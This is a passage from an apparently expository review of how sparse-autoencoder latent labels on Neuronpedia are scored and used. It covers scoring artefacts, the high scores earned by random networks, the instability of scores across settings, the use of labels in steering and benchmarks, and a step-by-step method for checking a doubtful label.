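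The count rule has an unfair advantage because Chen told it n, which depends on activations that the scorer doesn't have. Two other rules needed only the marks. One answered "yes" to snippets with fewer marks than the highest count in the run, and the other answered "yes" if all the marks were next to one another. Chen found these rules after seeing the data, which makes their first results less trustworthy. A further test, with rules and predictions fixed in advance, therefore used 500 new latents from the same dictionary:

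| Scorer or rule | GPT-2, first 500 latents | GPT-2, 500 new latents | Gemma 2 2B, 12 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Count rule, told n | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's highest count | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| All marks adjacent | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |

The results for the new GPT-2 latents were almost the same as before. The evidence from Gemma is weaker because it comes from only 27 runs. Counting marks still worked when the rule was given n, since inactive snippets had about twice as many marks as active ones. Without n, the better rule beat the language models by 0.04, but the uncertainty range was −0.13 to 0.17, so the advantage may not be real. The peak could be anywhere in the 127-token Gemma snippets, so checking the centre token scored only 0.552, close to guessing.

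Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the scoring code. The program shuffles the snippets using the same random number generator, and the reconstruction reproduced the stored snippet order in all 2,030 runs in the study, which independently supports it. The exact version of the code Neuronpedia used is still uncertain.

The problem also occurs outside Neuronpedia. Chen built snippets following the default settings of EleutherAI's current software. Every inactive snippet had a mark on the same token, compared with 4.3% of active ones. A rule that checked this token scored 0.978. SAEBench avoids such clues because it uses detection, which doesn't mark tokens.

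Cropping affects simulation too. On Neuronpedia's GPT-2 snippets, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.732. If the centre token is the only active one, the score of this prediction is

`r = √((1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²))`

Here π is the share of tokens at the centre, 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the peak activations divided by their mean. The label does not appear in the formula. If all peaks are equally strong, κ is 0 and r is 1. With κ = 0.5, r is still 0.89.

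OpenAI's neuron test sets combine each neuron's strongest passages with random ones, so a prediction can score well by separating the two groups without identifying the right tokens. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, giving every token its passage's true average activation scored 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions scored 0.160. A label that correctly describes the topic of the strongest passages deserves some credit, but the pooled correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from identifying the topic and how much from identifying the tokens.

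### Whether the scorers used the clues

A scorer may ignore an available clue. Chen found that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when their centre token had no mark. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was 4 points and could be due to chance. If either model had followed the count rule, it would have accepted active snippets with n marks less often, but neither did.

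Chen then tested this more directly by giving each inactive snippet the same mark positions as an active one. This removed the clues and brought the scores of the count and centre rules down to about 0.50. When Chen reran Llama 3.1 70B on both versions of the snippets, its score changed by only −0.001, so it must have come from the words in the snippets, not the mark pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead, and its score rose by 0.028.

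The stored scores may therefore come partly or even mostly from using the labels. But a score of 0.838 alone isn't enough to establish this, because a rule that doesn't use the label scores 0.969.

### A control with ordinary text

To find out whether a scorer could do well without these clues, Chen built new test sets for 49 latents of the same GPT-2 dictionary. Most had ten passages of up to 64 tokens from web pages. Five contained an activation at a random position, and five were random. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It estimated the activation of each token from the label:

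| Prediction | Average pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, real label | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled label from another latent | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real label | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled label | 0.019 |
| Centre token only | 0.003 |

The real label did better than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 latents with Jev and 41 with Llama. Both models therefore used the labels, so simulation can measure something about them when the test passages don't reveal the answer.

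Cropping did not explain Jev's higher score of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets. When Chen varied length and centring separately, passages of 17 tokens scored 0.084 higher than passages of 64 tokens, while centring lowered the score by 0.006. Scores from short snippets therefore can't be compared directly with scores from longer passages, even if neither text contains a clue.

The study supports much weaker conclusions about rankings than about score levels. Latents that scored well on Neuronpedia's snippets also tended to score well on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.73), and a test fixed in advance found no evidence that the cropping clue had changed their order. But that test may not be sensitive enough. When Chen planted a centre clue in the new passages, Jev's scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so the experiment could not show whether the test would detect a real reordering.

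There is also little evidence about comparisons between dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131k latents and 0.73 for one with 16k. The count rule did slightly worse on the wider dictionary, so a scorer that followed it would have reduced this gap. In Chen's rerun, removing the clues changed the gap between the dictionaries by only 0.004. The narrower dictionary scored higher both with and without the clues, but the difference could be due to chance, so the rerun neither confirmed nor refuted the published order.

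Chen proposes that researchers treat a score as evidence about a label only if two conditions hold:

`score(real label) > S` and `score(shuffled label) ≤ S`

S is the best score that any rule in a list chosen beforehand achieves on the same snippets without using the label. Neuronpedia's stored runs fail the first condition. Chen also recommends four practices:

- report S next to every score;
- cut passages so that the peak falls at a random position, and include the start marker when running the model;
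- place marks in inactive snippets according to the same distribution as in active ones;
- for simulation, report separately how well the scorer ranks tokens within a passage.

Activations computed without the start marker can be badly wrong. For the GPT-2 snippets, the median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08 without the marker and 0.98 with it.

### High scores for random networks

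Even a sound test of a label measures only how well the label matches the latent's activations, not whether the latent represents something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on networks that could not have learned anything.

The experiment used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had their normal trained weights, some had their weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents per SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing. Each score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the largest model, the scores for trained and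 random networks overlapped.

Latents from a random network can get accurate labels because text already has structure. The word "lease" enters the network as the same vector every time, and random layers can keep it distinct enough from other words for an SAE to learn a latent for it. The label "the word 'lease'" is then correct and scores high. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, even when a word was repeated, and scores fell almost to chance.

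The trained networks did have different latents, but the fuzzing score missed the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

`H = −Σ q_t log q_t`

Here q_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 for a latent active on only one token and 2 for a latent equally active on four. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract patterns. In random models it tended to stay low, so most latents probably responded to one or a few particular tokens.

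The result does not apply equally to all models. In the smallest Pythia models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and earlier Anthropic research had found a clear difference in one-layer models. In a study of chess models, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess concepts such as a knight fork may be less rare in the data than most language concepts, so random layers would not reveal them in the same way.

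Other interpretability researchers seem to have accepted the finding with a qualification. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarised replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others as saying that the results were valid but partly due to the labelling and scoring pipeline. The commenter found it fairly unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model's own. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned features in a trained model, not that SAEs fail to find them.

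### High scores for nearly random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. They trained normal and restricted SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and had GPT-4o mini label 200 latents from each. Another copy of GPT-4o mini then used each label to sort 50 sequences that activated the latent from 50 that didn't. It was right 90% of the time for the normal BatchTopK SAE and 88% for the restricted one.

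This result is less surprising because the test depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and the encoder was trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze a random encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

The limit of 0.8 also leaves the decoder considerable freedom. If s is the starting direction and f is a useful direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the SAE can learn

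`d = 0.8 s + 0.6 f`

This direction satisfies the limit but has a similarity of 0.6 with f. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the restricted SAE could still learn a good deal about f. Completely random decoder directions are a stricter test. On another measure, the accuracy of a probe using one latent, they reached 69%, close to the normal SAE's 72%.

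The experiment therefore shows that a good label score is weak evidence that a latent's direction is meaningful, which matters to anyone who wants to steer with it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that developers compare new SAEs with these restricted versions, because a clear improvement would be stronger evidence of learned features than a high score alone.

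### Settings that change the scores

Researchers also use average label scores to compare SAE architectures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these scores depend on other choices. The study used BatchTopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, with Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. It changed one setting at a time: the corpus, the random draw of ten examples from the 100 strongest, the explainer, or the wording of the label.

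They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

`ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)`

Suppose the variance in scores between latents is 0.01, and the variance between runs for the same latent is 0.03. The ICC is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25, which counts as poor. Values above 0.75 count as good. An estimate near or below zero means the scores don't reliably distinguish one latent from another.

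| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

In each cell, the first value is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Fuzzing, the method behind Neuronpedia's stored scores, was the only method that remained unreliable when a paraphrase replaced the label. Detection was the most stable overall. But with either detection or simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw of examples overlapped with the ten from another draw about as much as random selections would.

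The low values in the top row have more than one cause. Each draw led to a new label, so the values reflect differences in the labels as well as in the scoring. Changing the corpus can also reveal real specialisation, since a latent for program code may have no good examples in Wikipedia. But scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. The simulation results need particular caution because the published prompt specifies one number per text, while the original method requires one per token.

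Together, the four settings accounted for more of the variation in scores than SAE architecture did, for every method and both models. For simulation on Pythia, which examples were sampled accounted for 59% of the variation on its own, and architecture for less than 7%. The largest difference between two architectures on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation, but the same pair differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

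Some comparisons of architectures can still be useful, because the percentages describe the scores of single latents, and averaging removes much of the noise from random draws. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 250 latents has a standard error of about 0.013. But averaging doesn't help with a setting that shifts all scores in the same direction. The mean simulation score for Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across the four corpora, so a gap of 0.05 between papers that used different corpora may have nothing to do with their SAEs.

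van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting the corpus, the selection of examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They studied only one layer per model and did not vary the scorer, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Repetition also can't detect the marking clues on Neuronpedia, because a clue that is present in every run does not make the scores vary.

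The other tests in SAEBench have reliability problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin repeated evaluations of the same SAE with different random seeds, compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and checked whether the metrics could distinguish stages of training. SCR and TPP failed more than one of these checks at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using them to evaluate SAEs. The SCR and TPP scores on Neuronpedia's page for the layer 12 dictionary are therefore a poor reason to choose it over another.

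## Relying on labels in research, and checking them first

Researchers use labels to search for concepts, read attribution graphs, choose latents for steering, define the concepts in benchmarks and train new explainers. A wrong label causes a different problem in each case, and some are hard to notice afterwards.

### Searching for a concept

A label search can return a latent whose label mentions the concept even though the latent responds to something else. It can also miss a latent that responds to the concept but has a different label or no label. Testing the returned latents on new text can expose false matches, but it can't reveal the latents that the search missed.

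In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, finding latents first and then looking up their labels. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each criterion, they selected latents that were active disproportionately often on either the summaries experts had rated highly or those they had rated poorly. At layer 53 of Gemma 3, this gave 140 different latents.

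Neuronpedia had labels for 113 of the latents. Many latents met the test for more than one criterion, so there were 282 latent-criterion pairs. In 38 of these pairs (13%), the label contained a keyword related to the criteria. The share ranged from 10% to 17% across the four criteria. Most matches were accidental. For example, "code structure delimiters" matched only because it contains the word "structure". A few labels, such as "errors and mistakes", were about text quality.

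Simple classifiers that used the latents nevertheless agreed with the experts better than Gemma's own ratings did on three of the four criteria. A researcher who had searched for "coherence" or "fluency" would have missed most of these latents.

The labels may still have been correct. The largest group, 36 latents, had labels about numbers, and Haldar and colleagues read the activations just before the model gave a rating from 1 to 5. The labels also came from examples in general web text, which may not show what a latent does when the model is rating a summary.

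For Qwen 3.5, Neuronpedia had a dictionary only for layer 31. The study's main results came from layer 53, so the site had no labels for the latents behind them. At layer 31, 11% of the pairs matched a keyword.

Labels can be more informative about large groups of latents. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, selected 4,435 latents from three models whose average activation on a text tended to rise with the text's rating as a narrative. They assigned each latent to the aspect of narrative with which its activation correlated most strongly: agency, the sequence of events, or the building of a world. They then tested whether Neuronpedia's labels alone were enough to predict these categories:

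| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labels from the other two models | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no examples | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights the three categories equally. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels before the study, from different texts, so the labels must contain some information about what the latents respond to.

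A label alone is not nearly enough to classify a single latent reliably. Three Gemma latents had the labels "punctuation marks and sentence endings", "end punctuation in sentences" and "punctuation and sentence-ending cues", but their activations put them in the categories of agency, events and world building, respectively.

### Reading attribution graphs

On Neuronpedia, a reader can hover over a node in an attribution graph to see the latent's label. The reader can then combine the labels along a path into an account of how the model reached its next token. A wrong label can make this account false, though it doesn't change the links between nodes, which come from the model's weights and activations.

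A longer path is more likely to include a wrong label. If 70% of labels were right and errors were independent, all the labels on a path of five latents would be right 17% of the time (0.7^5). The 70% is an assumption, because the audits described earlier covered SAEs and these graphs use transcoders.

Short labels can also mislead readers. For example, the label "cities" describes the output of latent 5943. In a graph for a question about Texas, a reader might think it means that the model recognised a city in the question, when the latent was helping to produce the answer. Users can save part of a graph and share it by link, as Lin explains, so other readers may make the same mistake.

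### Choosing a latent to steer with

Most labels describe the text that activates a latent, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Someone who searches for "apple" and steers with one of the results may not get a model that writes about apples.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are also among its top 20 logits. To find its output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the latent's activation sharply. They then looked at whichever of the top 20 logit tokens the model now ranked highest:

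`P = (1 − r/V) × p`

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the vocabulary size. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so unless the token ranks very low, the first factor is close to 1 and the score nearly equals the rise in the token's probability.

Two latents from Gemma 2 show the difference:

| | Layer 8, latent 9508 | Layer 22, latent 8827 |
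|---|---|---|
| Top logits | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Well-chosen steering strength | No useful effect at any strength shown | A coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair |
| Excessive strength | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

The label "primary" would be accurate for latent 9508. At high strength, steering with this latent makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", but steering doesn't make the model write "primary" itself.

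In a sample of 100 latents per layer, high output scores occurred mainly in the last third of the model. Steering success was measured as the average number of top logit tokens in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. Removing latents with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the sample, raised this average from roughly 0.5–0.6 to about 1. Removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Some improvement was to be expected, because the output score also depends on the top logit tokens.

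Choosing latents by their activations instead of their labels doesn't always find the best ones for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were not the best set for steering towards it.

### Labels as benchmark concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark from Stanford, takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope dictionaries, downloaded in November 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of these labels. The benchmark covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 labels per layer.

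For each label, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that expressed the concept. The negative examples included texts that used a related word in another sense. Each method then had two tasks: detecting the concept in new texts, and steering the model to include it in answers to ordinary instructions. An LLM judge rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

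`score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)`

The overall score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. In a later study that used the same ratings, a model steered with a latent for alcohol translated "good evening" into French correctly, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The response was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction-following and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5.

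| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent to which the label belongs | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen again using the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Detection is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

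AxBench tests a latent together with its label, so a misleading label puts the SAE at a disadvantage. For the "belt" latent described earlier, which responds only to an idiom, GPT-4o mini would write about clothing. The supervised methods would learn from those texts and could do well, while the latent would fail even if it detected the idiom perfectly.

For the last row, Wu and colleagues searched each dictionary for the latent that best separated the example texts, which raised average detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained a much better detector of the concept than the latent with that label. Steering didn't improve, so inaccurate descriptions of the input can't fully explain the poor steering results. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' performance at least partly to the labels, which they describe as skewed towards single tokens.

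Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and left out latents with low output scores:

| Steering with SAE latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the gain was there before they removed any latents, especially at layer 31, so that part must come from other differences between the two experiments. The filtered scores also leave out the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the LoRA scores (0.602 and 0.580) include all 500 concepts.

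In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels altogether. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and used this share to predict the post's tags. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each site.

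On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, tags from several sites gave steering scores close to LoRA's but below prompting's. Steering with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels, however, worked about as poorly as in AxBench.

Better labels only partly explained why the latents Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones. The selected latents still did better when both groups used Neuronpedia's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, and the 50 best matches are weak evidence about a typical latent. The method did not work well with Llama Scope.

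The judge can also cause a low score. One latent with the tag "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge rated the concept 0. A low score can therefore come from the latent, the label or the judge's reading of the label.

### Training other explainers

When researchers train an explainer on Neuronpedia's labels, it can learn any error that many of the labels share.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained a small adapter that converts a latent's direction h into an input the model can describe in words:

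`f(h) = α × h + b`

Training leaves the language model unchanged and, for Llama 3.1 8B, sets only 4,097 numbers: the scale α and the 4,096 entries of b. Pepper and colleagues attribute about 85% of the improvement in validation loss (the error on examples held out of training) to b, which is the same for every latent. Much of what the adapter learned must therefore be common to all the labels, probably including their usual form and wording.

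One study compared six candidate labels per latent on Llama Scope latents held out from training. The hit rate is how often a text written from a label activated the latent at all. Detection F1 measures how well the label helps a scorer recognise texts that activate the latent.

| Labels for Llama Scope latents | Hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's | 36.6% | 0.722 |
| Neuronpedia's, plus five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 |
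| Adapter trained on Neuronpedia's labels | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| Adapter trained on labels from the company Goodfire | 47.6% | 0.677 |

The adapter did better than its training labels on one measure and slightly worse on the other. A larger adapter matched Neuronpedia's 0.722 on detection. Adapters of the same form also had different strengths depending on which of the two training sets they used. Anyone who trains an explainer should therefore test it on real activations, not just on agreement with its training labels.

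### Checking a doubtful label

A researcher can check a label in five steps:

1. Read weaker activations as well as the strongest ones.
2. Write new texts that should activate the latent, and similar texts that should not.
3. Look at the tokens that follow the activations, and at the top logits.
4. Remove the latent or steer with it, and compare the effect with that of random latents.
5. Record exactly which latent and label the test covered.

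Latent 14110 in Gemma 2 2B's layer 20 transcoder is a good candidate for such a check. Its older label was "bracketed citation numbers within texts", but the newer method labelled it "say 8" because an 8 followed the peak activation in every strong example.

**Weaker activations.** The latent is active on far too many tokens for an 8 to follow each time, so the label "say 8" can describe only some of its activations. To find out which, the researcher can run the transcoder locally, divide the activations into ranges by strength, and read 20 random passages from each range. If an 8 follows most activations in the top range and almost none below it, the label fits only the strongest activations.

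**New texts.** The latent can't depend on a token that the model hasn't read yet. A latent that helps the model write "8" should therefore be active where the earlier text makes an 8 likely. Four kinds of text can separate the two labels:

| | An 8 is likely next | Another digit is likely next |
|---|---|---|
| In a citation | "as shown in [6, 7," | "as shown in [2, 3," |
| Elsewhere | "2, 4, 6," | "1, 2, 3," |

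The latent should be active at the end of the texts in the left column if "say 8" is right, and on the texts in the top row if "citation numbers" is right. Activity on all four would suggest a broader label, such as one about lists of numbers. The researcher should write several texts of each kind and add ordinary context before them.

It is important to test a label on similar texts that should not activate the latent, because the latent may respond to a few words instead of the labelled concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested the top 100 candidate reasoning latents in each combination of model, layer and dataset by inserting each latent's most activating tokens into texts that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

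**Following tokens and top logits.** The tokens that follow latent 14110's activations are 8s, but its top logits are unrelated to the number. This evidence doesn't show whether the latent raises the probability of an 8 through the five layers after layer 20 or only tends to be active before one.

**Removing the latent.** This step tests the effect directly. Liu and colleagues removed SAE latents by subtracting their contribution from the activation vector:

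`x' = x − z_i × d_i`

Here z_i is the latent's activation and d_i is its direction. This subtraction leaves everything else in x unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. For a transcoder, the researcher makes the same subtraction from the MLP's output. The researcher then compares the probability of "8" before and after the subtraction, on passages where the latent is strongly active.

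A comparison with other latents is needed because any change to the activations can alter the output. When Liu and colleagues removed their narrative latents from Llama, the average agency rating of its texts fell by 1.53 points on a five-point scale. Removing the same number of random latents lowered the rating by 0.06 points.

The random sets matched the narrative latents in number but not in layer or strength. The mismatch matters even more when testing a single latent, because a random one will usually be inactive on the passage, so removing it will change nothing. A fairer comparison uses latents from the same dictionary that are active on the same token and contribute a similar amount.

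Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing latent 14110 lowers the probability of "8" from 0.30 to 0.12, while removing any of ten comparison latents leaves it between 0.27 and 0.31. This would be good evidence that the latent promotes "8" in those passages. The researcher should also check the other digits, because if the probability of "7" falls just as sharply in passages where a 7 is likely, "say a digit" would be a better label. If removing latent 14110 has no more effect than removing the others, "say 8" describes what tends to come next in the text rather than what the latent does.

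Steering experiments need a similar comparison with random latents steered at the same strength. Steering strongly in almost any direction can make a model repeat itself, and the repeated word may happen to fit the label.

The record for this latent should include `gemma-2-2b`, `20-gemmascope-transcoder-16k`, the number 14110, the exact label, the method `np_max-act-logits`, the explainer, the date, and the test texts with their activations.

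The full source name is important because a latent's number identifies it only within its dictionary. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) lists a latent numbered 10,969 at both layer 40 and layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, with password-related labels for both. Latents with the same number in different dictionaries are normally unrelated, so this could be a coincidence or a copying error, which a reader could check with the full source names.

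### When a label is enough

A label is enough to form a hypothesis. A researcher who finds 200 latents that distinguish two kinds of text can use the labels to decide which to examine first. If a label is wrong, the researcher loses a few minutes, as long as they test the latent before drawing a conclusion. But it is a mistake to discard the remaining latents because their labels seem irrelevant, as the labels about numbers in Haldar and colleagues' study show.

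A label alone cannot support a published claim about what a latent represents or does. The claim that a latent responds to passwords should rest mainly on weaker activations and new texts. The claim that it makes a model write about passwords also needs an intervention. When a claim covers thousands of labels, checking every latent is impractical, but the researcher can check a random sample and report how many labels were right.

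Tatsat and Shater, at the bank Barclays, followed part of this approach. They trained classifiers on SAE latents to predict whether an AI agent needs to use a tool, such as a search for financial data, and how risky its next action is. For a few important latents, they had a language model write labels from the examples that activated each one most strongly. They treated Neuronpedia's descriptions "only as a cross-check rather than as ground truth", and their own labels as aids to interpretation, not definitive names.

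The cross-check can miss errors, because two labels based on the same strong examples can share the same mistake. Tatsat and Shater also set important latents to zero and measured the effect on the classifier. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, zeroing the top ten changed four of ten decisions, while zeroing random latents had a negligible effect. This shows that the classifier depended on those latents, but not that their labels were right or that the agent itself used them, so Tatsat and Shater leave claims about what causes the agent's tool use to future work.

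Some claims don't depend on labels. Haldar and colleagues report which latents predict the experts' ratings without claiming to know what those latents encode, so their main result would still hold if every label on Neuronpedia changed.
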